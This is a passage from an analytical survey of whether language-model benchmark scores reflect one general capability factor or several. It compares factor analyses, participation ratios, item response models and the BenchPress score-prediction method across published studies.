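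The language-modelling factor is easier to explain. Four of the tasks measure language modelling, mainly how well a model predicts the next piece of ordinary text. They correlate with one another at 0.73 to 0.96, but at only 0.15 to 0.37 with GSM8K, a school maths test. Some of the 29 models had undergone instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). Instruction tuning is therefore a plausible second way for models to differ, but its effect would be hard to see in a sample of only tuned models or a set of benchmarks without text-prediction tests.

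Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were near-copies, so the researchers removed models with very similar scores or names until 591 remained. Two larger samples, of 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results. They used 12 tests, chosen to represent four broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73.

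The four-ability model failed, producing impossible negative variances. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model did not fit well either. Ilić and Gignac settled on a bifactor model, in which every test reflects a general factor and the knowledge and reading tests also reflect a narrower factor independent of it. They also had to let three pairs of very similar tests correlate beyond what the factors explained. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance (the sum of its squared loadings, 7.87, divided by the number of tests, 12). Ilić's earlier solo analysis of the Open LLM Leaderboard and GLUE, an older set of language tests, had given 85%.

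Ilić and Gignac compare their 66% with the 40 to 50% that a general factor typically explains in people. They offer some reasons for the gap that are unrelated to intelligence. The AI tests had a very high median reliability of 0.97, partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. The battery was also narrow, with nine of the 12 tests assembled from parts of one benchmark, MMLU. The three measures of specialised knowledge were practically the same test, correlating at 0.98 or more.

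*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) reports a principal component analysis of 77 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the scores. The second emphasised maths and coding, the third mainly programming, and the three together captured about 97%. A separate analysis of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave similar results.

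### Recent results

Later studies with newer models have also mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, as published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The analysis did not include the study's own tests, which are adapted from neuropsychology.

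*One Capability or Many?* reports that the first eigenvalue on its set of frontier models was 9.53, far above the 1.79 expected from random data, and that no other eigenvalue passed parallel analysis. Using ranks or logit-transformed scores increased the first component's share. But parallel analysis can miss a second component when the first is this large. The first component's 79.4% share implies that there were 12 benchmarks, so the other eleven eigenvalues add up to only about 2.5. A second component would have needed more than half of that to count as significant.

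*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar first factor, which explained almost 70% of the variance in its data, but a different number of factors. Up to three components passed parallel analysis, and the researchers used three. In some of their prediction tests, two factors, or more than three, worked better.

The largest sample comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where Sha and Zhao found a participation ratio of 1.66. It had scores for 4,576 models on six benchmarks, and the first component captured 75.6% of the variance. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, had a rank correlation of 0.96 with BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning puzzles. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the participation ratio by less than 0.02. Removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about format, changed it by 0.30, more than removing any other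 benchmark.

Epoch AI correlated benchmarks from its own collection of results, keeping only those that shared at least five models with every other benchmark. This left 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch gives both numbers), with a median rank correlation of 0.73. Epoch also sorted them by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 between categories. A separate maths ability, for example, should make two maths benchmarks correlate more with each other than with a coding benchmark. Benchmarks in the same category do correlate more, but only slightly. The individual correlations are rough, because with five models and no ties a rank correlation can change only in steps of 0.1.

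Epoch's other analysis, in the post on general capability and "Claudiness", applied principal component analysis to benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance, with positive weights on all the main benchmarks. The second was on the borderline of significance in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on two visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Epoch named this component "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

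This second component makes sense because Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, where a model works through a programming task on its own. But many of the scores behind it were missing, and Epoch estimated each one from the five models with the most similar results, giving closer ones more weight. If a Claude model's closest matches are mostly other Claude models, this method would copy the family's strengths and weaknesses into the estimates and make the component look stronger.

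Epoch's two results also differ more than one might expect. If 15 benchmarks all correlated at 0.73, the first component would capture 75% of the variance, rather than the half that Epoch found. Both analyses used the same organisation's data, but one used ranks on a small set of well-covered benchmarks, while the other used scores on a wider set and included estimated values.

### One factor or three?

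The clearest conflict is between Burnell and colleagues, whose largest factor explained only 33% of the variance, and the studies in which a single factor explained two thirds or more. Most of this gap comes from a step called rotation.

A factor analysis with three factors has infinitely many solutions that fit the data equally well. Researchers usually rotate the factors to the solution that is easiest to interpret, in which each test loads mainly on one factor. This rotation divides any general factor among the others. Burnell and colleagues used a version that lets the factors correlate, so the general factor appears only in the correlations between their three factors, which were 0.22, 0.43 and 0.51. A bifactor model like the one Ilić and Gignac used includes the general factor from the start and attributes as much of the shared variance to it as possible.

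The first principal component avoids this problem because it involves no rotation. An equally weighted sum of the 27 rescaled HELM scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1, has a variance of 1 + 26 × 0.56, or about 15.5. The first component has the largest variance of any weighted sum of this kind, so it captures at least 57% of the total variance of 27. The sum of the squared correlations limits its share to 63%. The same calculations for the 12 tests used by Ilić and Gignac give a share between 75% and 77%.

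| Study | Models | Tests | Largest factor or component reported | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% | 57–63% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | 75–77% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% | nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | at least 75% |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | 76% | 76% |

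The study that found three factors therefore also has a dominant first component, though a weaker one than in the other studies. The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. The published HELM correlations give a participation ratio of 2.5, compared with 1.7 for the tests that Ilić and Gignac used. Leaving out the four language-modelling tasks lowers the HELM figure to 2.2. Burnell and colleagues warned that the results of any factor analysis depend on the tasks included.

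The choice of models can matter even more. Among 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR (a set of long reasoning problems). Across the full leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5. Six of the 15 pairs of benchmarks had significantly negative correlations in the smaller selection, while all 15 had positive correlations in the full leaderboard. Range restriction probably explains part of the difference, since the full leaderboard includes many weak and obscure models.

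The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. In Ilić and Gignac's data, parallel analysis kept one factor, but an acceptable fit required two. These results are compatible because a test of fit is sensitive to any correlation that the factor model leaves unexplained, not just to large components. With 591 AI models in the sample, even a small leftover correlation is detectable.

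The method used to fill in missing scores may have affected Epoch's result, but it is unlikely to have had much effect in other studies. Ruan and colleagues used a method that assumes a few components, which would favour a low-dimensional result, but less than 1% of their scores were missing.

### Model size

Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, and this alone can produce a general factor. If size explains half the variance on each of two benchmarks, the benchmarks will correlate at 0.5 even if they have nothing else in common. In a sample of models with 100 million to 100 billion parameters, the general factor could mostly measure model size.

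In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined how much of the correlation between tasks model size explains, using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 BBH tasks. Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve to each task, predicting scores from the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained from 12% of the variance in scores (on Web of Lies, a logic puzzle) to 52% (on Ruin Names, a wordplay task). Subtracting these predictions lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% of the variance to 49%.

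A rough calculation shows how much of the general factor this removed. If size explains a share $s$ of the variance on every task, removing it turns an average correlation of 0.64 into

$$\frac{0.64 - s}{1 - s}$$

When $s$ is 0.31, which is about half of 0.64, this equals 0.48. So size accounts for about half of what the tasks have in common, and the other half remains among models of the same size.

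Kearns then built a "structured capabilities" model that includes size explicitly. In ordinary factor analysis, a model's capabilities are unknown quantities inferred only from its scores. Here they also depend on its parameter count:

$$f_j = w \log n_j + e_j$$

where $f_j$ is the list of capabilities of model $j$, $n_j$ is its number of parameters, $w$ contains one number per capability for how strongly it rises with size, and $e_j$ is the part that size does not explain. The capabilities then determine the benchmark scores through loadings, as in Spearman's equation, with a separate error for each task. Kearns also corrected the scores for guessing and applied a logit transform.

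In an ordinary five-factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing tasks, the second on tasks that require common sense or recognizing sarcasm, and the third on tasks that require keeping track of several steps. Kearns concluded that the general factor was "illusory" and a stand-in for model size.

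A comparison in the thesis undercuts this conclusion. Kearns also ran the analysis on the transformed scores without including size, and the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14% of the common variance, almost exactly the same split as with size included. So the dominant factor must have broken up mostly because of the transform, or the way the rotation responded to it, and not because the analysis accounted for size. The factors in these models can also correlate with one another, so a general factor could still lie behind the two factors that the large one split into.

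The evidence on fit is mixed. On the transformed scores, adding size slightly worsened the comparative fit index, from 0.984 to 0.978. It improved the Akaike information criterion, which weighs how probable a model makes the data against its number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). But size is extra information about each language model, and any variable that helped predict the scores could have improved this criterion.

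Kearns also tested prediction on each of the 19 tasks. He estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18 tasks, then used the weakest 80% of models on the remaining task to learn how those capabilities related to scores on it. From this relationship, he predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

| Method | Average squared error on the strongest 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 |
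| Five principal components | 1.47 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 |

The structured model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the average improvement came from a single task, Temporal Sequences. The two methods were also not fully comparable, because Kearns computed the principal components from raw scores and the structured capabilities from transformed ones. The test does clearly show that parameter count is a much worse predictor than other benchmark scores, so the general factor cannot be only a measure of size.

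Two studies suggest that model size only partly explains why benchmark scores correlate. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between parameter count and their general factor, which leaves most of the factor's variance unexplained. On the full Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that all 15 correlations between benchmarks stayed positive after they controlled for size, although the one between MATH and MuSR fell from about 0.5 to 0.32.

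Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though, because a small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on less. Ruan and colleagues used training compute, the number of calculations in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained over 90% of its variance. Families differed in how capable their models were at the same compute. Some of what remains after controlling for parameter count may therefore reflect the amount of training data and the efficiency of the training method.

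### Redundancy, cause and time

The best-supported finding from these analyses is that some benchmarks are redundant. Sha and Zhao found that BBH and MMLU-Pro ranked models in nearly the same order in all seven groups they checked, with rank correlations from 0.88 to 0.97. Anyone who wants a rough ranking of similar models could run just one of the two benchmarks.

Redundant benchmarks can still affect individual models' rankings. Removing MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard's average moved 1,477 models by more than 100 places, and the top model fell to fourth. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six benchmarks at random, a different model came first in 38% of trials. The overall leader ranked 441st in maths. Even when the first component explains three quarters of the variance, models can still differ in ways that matter to someone choosing one for a particular job.

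Correlations among benchmark scores do not show what caused them. Model size is one possible cause, but developers could also create a general factor by working on many unrelated skills at once. Epoch calls this the "contingent" explanation, as opposed to a "deep" one in which a single ability drives performance on all the benchmarks. It notes that the scores look much the same in both cases.

Comparing these studies by date does not show whether models are converging, because the studies used different test batteries. The participation ratio was 2.5 for the models Burnell and colleagues analysed in 2023 and 1.7 for those Ilić and Gignac analysed in 2024. A lower ratio is consistent with convergence, but dropping just four tasks removed more than a third of the gap.

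In a single table that spans many years, the size of the first component also does not show whether the newest models are becoming more alike or less. It will be large in both cases, because the gap between generations outweighs the differences within each one. Epoch points out that scores on METR's time-horizon test, which measures how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

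## Analyses of individual test questions

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show which ones a model got right. Suppose a maths benchmark has 100 algebra questions and 100 geometry questions. One model answers 80 of the algebra questions and 40 of the geometry questions correctly, and another does the reverse. Both score 60%, so they look identical in a score matrix with one column per benchmark, but different in a matrix with one column per question.

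Question-level data can also show differences between models that aren't real. If two equally good models each have an independent 60% chance of getting any given question right, one will be right and the other wrong on about 48% of the questions (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Averaging over questions removes most of this noise, but a question-level analysis keeps all of it, and the participation ratio includes it as variation among models.

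The measured dimensionality of MMLU-Pro depends heavily on whether scores are analysed by question or by subject. Sha and Zhao analysed the results of 47 models on the benchmark, which has 12,257 questions in 14 subjects. The participation ratio was 6.8 by question but only 1.1 by subject. Rank correlations between subjects averaged 0.95, and the correlation between maths and physics was 0.99.

Averaging alone can produce correlations this high. If every pair of questions correlated at only 0.1, averages over 875 questions (the mean number per subject) would correlate at

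$$\frac{875 \times 0.1}{1 + 874 \times 0.1} = 0.99$$

Sha and Zhao conclude that the 14 subjects measure a single ability, which they call general knowledge retrieval. The correlations show that a model's score in one subject predicts its rank in the others well, but they provide much less evidence about whether the individual questions require the same ability.

### The BenchScope survey

Sha and Zhao's survey covers 22 score matrices, with ratios from 1.2 to 33. Only 13 of them have one column per question, and these come from six benchmarks, because four are versions of BigCodeBench and five are versions of SWE-bench. The other nine of the 22 matrices use coarser scores. The matrix for GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, has only three columns, one per difficulty level, so its ratio could not exceed 3. The table shows one matrix from each of the six question-level benchmarks.

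| Benchmark | Content | Questions | Models | First-component share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Programming with software libraries | 1,140 | 153 | 16.5% | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software bugs | 500 | 134 | 34.4% | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 12,257 | 47 | 36.4% | 6.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 1,055 | 52 | 37.0% | 6.2 |
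| LiveBench | Mixed | 494 | 195 | 33.5% | 5.9 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 1,000 | 109 | 81.0% | 1.5 |

All these ratios are far below the values for shuffled data. When compared at the same size, 300 questions and 50 models, BigCodeBench still had a ratio of 19.7, against 7.5 for SWE-bench Verified and 1.5 for BFCL. The finite-sample formula from Chun and colleagues predicts 19.8 for BigCodeBench at that size, so the smaller matrix accounts for the drop from 28.9.

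The choice of models can matter more than the number of models. When Sha and Zhao used results from 118 models instead of 47 on almost the same set of MMLU-Pro questions, the ratio was 20.8 instead of 6.8. The same finite-sample formula predicts that going from 47 to 118 similar models would raise the ratio only to about 7.4, so most of the increase must come from which models were included, although Sha and Zhao suggest that more models reveal more dimensions. The larger set came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which has many weak models, and guessing on multiple-choice questions may account for some of the extra variation.

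The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model can use outside software by writing correctly formatted requests to it. Sha and Zhao grouped its 20 task categories by how strongly their scores correlated and found seven clusters. Simple requests in Python, Java and JavaScript formed one cluster, with correlations of up to 0.84. One category correlated negatively with most of the others. It tests whether a model recognises that none of the available functions is relevant, so a model that calls functions too readily would do badly on it.

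Nearly all of this structure disappears when each question is analyzed separately. The second component captures 26% of the variance among BFCL categories but only 5% among questions. One likely reason is that a category-level analysis gives every category equal weight, however few questions it contains. Sha and Zhao warn that category averages can exaggerate dimensionality for this reason. But the averages gave the lower estimate in their own MMLU-Pro data, and neither level of analysis is consistently more accurate.

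### BigCodeBench: from 29 dimensions to one or two

BigCodeBench has the highest ratio in the survey, even though its only label is practical coding. Sha and Zhao's own checks greatly reduce the number of dimensions.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 28.9 |
| Participation ratio, corrected for pass/fail scoring | about 16 |
| Components that beat shuffled data | 8 |
| Components that recur when the models are split in half | 1 or 2 |

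With a first-component share of 16.5%, the ratio can be as high as 1/0.165², or 36.7. The ratio is high mainly because the first component is small, which could mean that the tasks require many different abilities or that the results are noisy.

To separate these possibilities, Sha and Zhao ran a parallel analysis with 100 shuffled copies of the results. The first component was 12 times the threshold, the eighth was only 1.03 times the threshold, and the ninth fell below it. A similar analysis in their appendix kept nine components. A dominant first component can hide smaller ones from this kind of test, but that is less of a concern here because the first component explains less than 20% of the variance.

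Sha and Zhao then randomly split the 153 models in half 50 times and checked whether the same components appeared in both halves. The average correlation between halves was 0.86 for the first component, 0.69 for the second, and below 0.5 for the rest. They therefore consider the first component reliable and the second marginal, although they also write that two or three are reproducible.

This last test may be too strict, because each half has only about 76 models. A rough calculation from random-matrix theory suggests that even a real component as large as the third would correlate at only about 0.5 or 0.6 between halves this small. The later components could therefore be real but too weak to recover from so few models.

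Some of the components have plausible interpretations. The second separates models specialised for code from general-purpose ones, and the third separates instruction-tuned models from base models. But a plausible interpretation does not show that a component is real. The ninth also has one, with web-scraping tasks at one end and data-analysis tasks at the other, yet it captures just 1.2% of the variance, about as much as noise would.

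### Do topic labels matter?

Sha and Zhao also tested whether BigCodeBench's high ratio comes from the variety of software libraries in its tasks. The ratio was about 18 for 100 tasks that all used pandas, a library for data analysis, and about 19 for 100 tasks spread across seven libraries. Tasks that shared more libraries were only slightly more likely to be passed by the same models (a correlation of 0.06). Sha and Zhao infer that dimensionality depends on whether tasks make different logical demands, such as different algorithms or control flow, and that topic labels are a poor guide to it.

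The experiment supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Shared libraries, difficulty and solution length together explained 10.6% of the variation in how strongly pairs of tasks correlated. Sha and Zhao attribute the other 89% to the logical structure of the tasks, but they did not measure logical structure. Much of that 89% could be noise, because the sampling error of a correlation with 153 models is about 0.08, and correlations between BigCodeBench tasks averaged only 0.13 in absolute value.

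Selecting the 100 tasks with the most similar pass/fail results lowered the ratio to about 10, which was bound to happen because the ratio is calculated from those similarities. The library experiment varied the topic, but all the tasks were short Python programs, so it can't show whether a mix of law, biology and programming questions would have a higher ratio than programming questions alone.

A comparison across benchmarks is even less conclusive. For 12 benchmarks, Sha and Zhao report a rank correlation of −0.04 between the number of advertised categories and the participation ratio. Without BigCodeBench, the correlation rises to 0.96. They call the result fragile. Unless there are many ties, the two figures are also incompatible, because adding a twelfth benchmark could not lower the correlation from 0.96 to below about 0.5.

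Their preprint contains other inconsistencies, some of which are possible to resolve:

- The first-component share for SWE-bench Verified is 34.4% in the main table but 50.5% in the text. A share of 50.5% would limit the participation ratio to 3.9, so only the table's figure fits the reported 7.9.
- The number of models needed for BigCodeBench to reach half its limiting ratio is 35 in the text but 3 to 7 in the appendix. The finite-sample formula implies that this number should roughly equal the limiting ratio, which Sha and Zhao estimate at 35.4, so the text is probably right.
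- BFCL has one significant component in the text and three in an appendix table.
- The ratio for 50 randomly chosen BigCodeBench tasks is 4.2, which is hard to reconcile with about 19 for 100 tasks from seven libraries.
- The decline in SWE-bench's ratio over successive agents is 28% in the text and 17% in a figure caption.

Several entries in Sha and Zhao's reference list have placeholder identifiers, so anyone relying on a work they cite should check the original. The main table is more trustworthy than the rest because its ratios and first-component shares are consistent with each other.

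### Item response models

Item response theory offers a way to analyse pass/fail results without treating every unexpected answer as a new dimension. In a common version, the probability that model $i$ passes question $j$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A strong model that fails an easy question has simply had an unlikely result. Versions with several abilities replace $a_j\theta_i$ with a weighted sum of them, using different weights for each question.

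Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *metabench*, used this approach to shorten six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions). Using results for over 5,000 models on 28,632 questions, they selected 858 that could reconstruct each benchmark's score with an average error of 1.24 percentage points. They estimated one ability per benchmark, and in a factor analysis of the six abilities, a single factor explained 79% of the variance. A second factor would have added 8%, separating MMLU and GSM8K from the other four benchmarks. The two-factor version fitted better, with a comparative fit index of 0.97 against 0.88, but they chose one factor for simplicity.

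They also tried two abilities within each benchmark, which changed the prediction errors by less than 0.1 points. This is only weak evidence that each benchmark measures one ability, because they were predicting total scores. In the algebra and geometry example, the two skills would explain which questions each model passes, but we could predict that both models score 60% without knowing about them.

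In *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference*, Huang and Gu (2026) analysed the same 858 questions with three factors, using results from 5,055 models. GSM8K questions had the largest weights on one factor, which they named quantitative reasoning. Questions from HellaSwag and WinoGrande, two tests of common sense, had the largest weights on another, which they named procedural commonsense. TruthfulQA questions had the largest weights on the third, which they named misconception resistance.

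Huang and Gu's three factors do not contradict the single factor in *metabench*. They set the number in advance because three factors gave stable and interpretable results, and they rotated the factors, which divides up any general factor. The factors also closely follow the boundaries between benchmarks, so they may partly reflect differences in question format. Kipnis and colleagues may have sharpened those boundaries by choosing questions that were informative about the ability measured by each question's own benchmark.

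*Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) defines 35 mathematical abilities in advance and specifies which of them each question requires. Its model can profile a language model's strengths in detail, but it doesn't estimate dimensionality, because the number of abilities is assumed.

For *BenchMIRT* (2026), the AI research institute Ai2 fitted a statistical model with several abilities to the results of 100 AI models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying which benchmarks belong together. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 named general reasoning and safety, and both reappeared when it repeated the analysis. All six reasoning benchmarks correlated with the general reasoning dimension, from 0.67 for MuSR to 0.97 for MMLU-Pro. Six of the ten safety benchmarks correlated with the safety dimension, with absolute values of 0.84 to 0.91.

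Some benchmarks did not match their labels. BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. Its questions require keeping track of who is who in a short story, so a low score may reflect poor reasoning rather than prejudice. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning because models score higher on it when they don't give the right answers.

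The fitted model correctly predicted 79% of the answers Ai2 had held back, compared with 70% for a method that used only each model's average on the benchmark. But the simpler method ignores how hard each question is, so the improvement does not show that two dimensions are better than one. The average was also slightly better than the fitted model at ranking models on held-out questions. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 notes that another set of benchmarks could produce different dimensions.

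A battery of only safety benchmarks produces a different result. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected results from 192 models on eight such benchmarks, with 5,067 usable questions. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two 69% and three 77%. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors, and another kept two.

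Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose three dimensions: refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The benchmark scores did not all correlate positively, so there was no positive manifold. Models that refused harmful requests more often on two of the benchmarks did worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77). How readily a model refuses depends partly on how its developer chooses to train it, so equally capable models can differ on this dimension.

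The same study found that estimates for individual questions can be unstable. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated their discrimination again in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the questions retained only 28% of their original discrimination. Adding statistical assumptions that penalise extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

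## Tests that predict hidden scores

Adding a factor to a factor analysis never worsens its fit to a table of scores, even if that factor captures only noise. Predicting hidden scores is a stricter test. Researchers hide some of the scores, estimate one, two, three or more factors from the rest, and predict the hidden scores with each version. They prefer the number of factors that gives the best predictions.

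The invented table of models A to D shows how a closer fit can give a worse prediction. Suppose an analyst hides model D's knowledge score, 75, and predicts it from maths. Models A, B and C scored 20, 40 and 60 on maths, and 55, 65 and 85 on knowledge. The best straight line narrowly misses these three points and predicts 98 for model D. A curve that passes through all three predicts 115, which is further from 75 and also impossible. An extra factor is like the bend in that curve. If it reflects a real difference between models, that difference should also appear in the hidden scores. A factor that fits noise in the visible scores will usually make the predictions worse, because the hidden scores have different noise.

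The number of factors that best predicts hidden scores may not be the true number. Each added factor requires another estimate for every model and every benchmark, and if the factor is real but weak, the added estimation error can outweigh the benefit. The test therefore measures how many factors the available data can support, and a fuller table might support more.

### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, ran this test on a table of recent models. They collected public scores up to May 2026, mostly from developers' announcements and reports, and kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, covering subjects from competition maths to computer vision and safety. Of the table's 11,172 cells, 2,604 (23%) were filled.

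Near-duplicate columns would make prediction trivial, so they tried to keep one column per family of benchmarks and one configuration per model. Some closely related benchmarks remained, including several years of AIME, a maths contest for school students.

One test compared different numbers of factors using a method called Soft-Impute. It starts with guesses for the missing scores, finds the few components that best reproduce the table of scores, replaces the guesses with the values those components give, and repeats until the values settle. The error on hidden scores was lowest with two components, for both raw and logit-transformed scores. Two components also worked best on the logit scale in a harder test, where the method learned the components from older models and then used a few of each newer model's scores to predict the others.

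Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared the versions by their median percentage error, which doesn't reflect how large the worst errors are. A third factor that mattered for only a tenth of the scores could therefore prevent many large errors and still barely change the median.

Their second argument uses parts of the table with no missing scores. In each part, two components captured more than 90% of the variance. The participation ratios below follow from the published percentages.

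| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two components | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% | 1.22 |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% | 1.58 |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% | 1.32 |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% | 1.24 |

This is much weaker evidence for a second factor than the prediction test. Six models can differ along at most five dimensions. In the last row, the first component leaves 10.4% of the variance for the other four. Even if that were split equally, the second would account for 2.6%, and the first two together would pass 92%. So reaching 90% with two components is little evidence that the second is real. The sub-tables with seven or more benchmarks have only 6 to 11 models, too few to establish a small component. The only sub-table with many models has four benchmarks.

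The analysis also used covariances, so benchmarks with a wide spread of scores counted for more. The sub-tables do support one dominant component, as do most of the factor analyses of whole-benchmark scores.

### Two factors, or three?

Zeng and Papailiopoulos then built a predictor, BenchPress, that fills in every missing score. It applies a logit transform to percentage scores, rescales each benchmark, and predicts the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

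$$\hat{x}_{mb} = \bar{x} + o_m + o_b + u_{m1}v_{b1} + u_{m2}v_{b2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the overall mean, $o_m$ is how far the model's average is from that mean, and $o_b$ is the same for the benchmark. The last two terms are the two factors. Each multiplies a number for the model by a number for the benchmark.

The rescaling has already given every benchmark a mean of zero, so the benchmark offset $o_b$ adds almost nothing. The model offset $o_m$ matters more. It raises or lowers all of a model's predictions by the same amount, as a general factor with equal weights on every benchmark would. The two factors describe what is left. BenchPress therefore uses three numbers per model, although it summarises its result as two numbers largely determining all of a model's scores. The number two comes from the Soft-Impute test, which had no offsets.

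The two factors come from a Soft-Impute-style completion of the table. The first is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it, most similar in size, and it ranks models much as their average scores do (a rank correlation of 0.89). Three quarters of the completed table consists of predictions, but 131 of the 133 benchmarks also correlated positively with this factor when only the reported scores were used.

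The second factor has coding and long-document benchmarks at one end and competition maths and web-search tasks at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are versions of Claude, which resembles Epoch's "Claudiness", though the benchmarks line up differently. The factor may also partly reflect the age of the models and benchmarks. The coding end includes Claude 3.5 Sonnet and older programming tests such as BigCodeBench, while the maths end includes GPT-5.4 and two maths contests from 2026. But some small, older models are also at the maths end, so age can't be the whole explanation.

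In a tensor-completion study of preference-based scores, which reflect which answers a judge prefers, three components captured about 95% of the scores. Tensor completion fills gaps in tables with more than two dimensions, such as model by task by judge. Three components is slightly more than in BenchPress, but the results don't conflict, because the captured share always grows as components are added and 95% is an arbitrary cutoff. By the same standard, two components would be enough for three of the four BenchPress sub-tables.

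### How accurate the predictions are

In the main test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the other half and from other models' scores. The median error was 4.6 percentage points. That is close to the noise in the data, since rerunning a benchmark can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and using different testing software can change it by more than 5.

Good predictions do not require exactly this set of factors. A method that predicted each benchmark from the few most correlated with it had almost the same median error, although it could make predictions for only about 84% of the hidden scores. GPT-5.5 had a median error of 4.7 points when given the scores of five similar models with all the names removed, and 3.5 points when the names were included. The names may have allowed it to use published results from its training data, or information about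 particular models that was not reflected in their other scores.

BenchPress predicted the rest of the table from five benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. The five were GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions), Codeforces (competitive programming) and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract visual puzzles). A cheaper set of five had a median error of 4.55 points. These figures are optimistic for two reasons. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks using the same table, and they warn against reading the result as a test on new data. They also counted the five known scores as predictions with zero error. If those made up 16% of all the scores, the most they could, the reported median would be about the 40th percentile of error among the scores BenchPress had to predict.

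A more realistic test used 27 models released after DeepSeek-R1 and up to GPT-5.1. For each one, BenchPress learned only from earlier models, then received a few of the new model's scores.

| Scores revealed | Median error on the new model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 points |
| 5 | 4.83 points |
| 10 | 2.57 points |

The same counting rule makes the improvement look larger than it was. If a model has 30 known scores, revealing ten of them sets a third of its errors to zero before BenchPress predicts anything. Still, the result with five scores is impressive because the method had no other information about the new model.

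Another experiment tested which benchmarks helped predict the target benchmark's scores. Removing all benchmarks that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target made predictions worse, but removing all the others in the target's category, such as every other maths benchmark, made no significant difference. That fits Epoch's finding that benchmarks correlate only slightly more within a category than between categories. If maths were a largely separate ability, removing the other maths benchmarks would probably have made predictions of maths scores worse.

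Scores were easier to predict for stronger models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. The convergence hypothesis predicts this pattern. But 51 of the 84 models were reasoning models, so the method also had more examples of that kind to learn from.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

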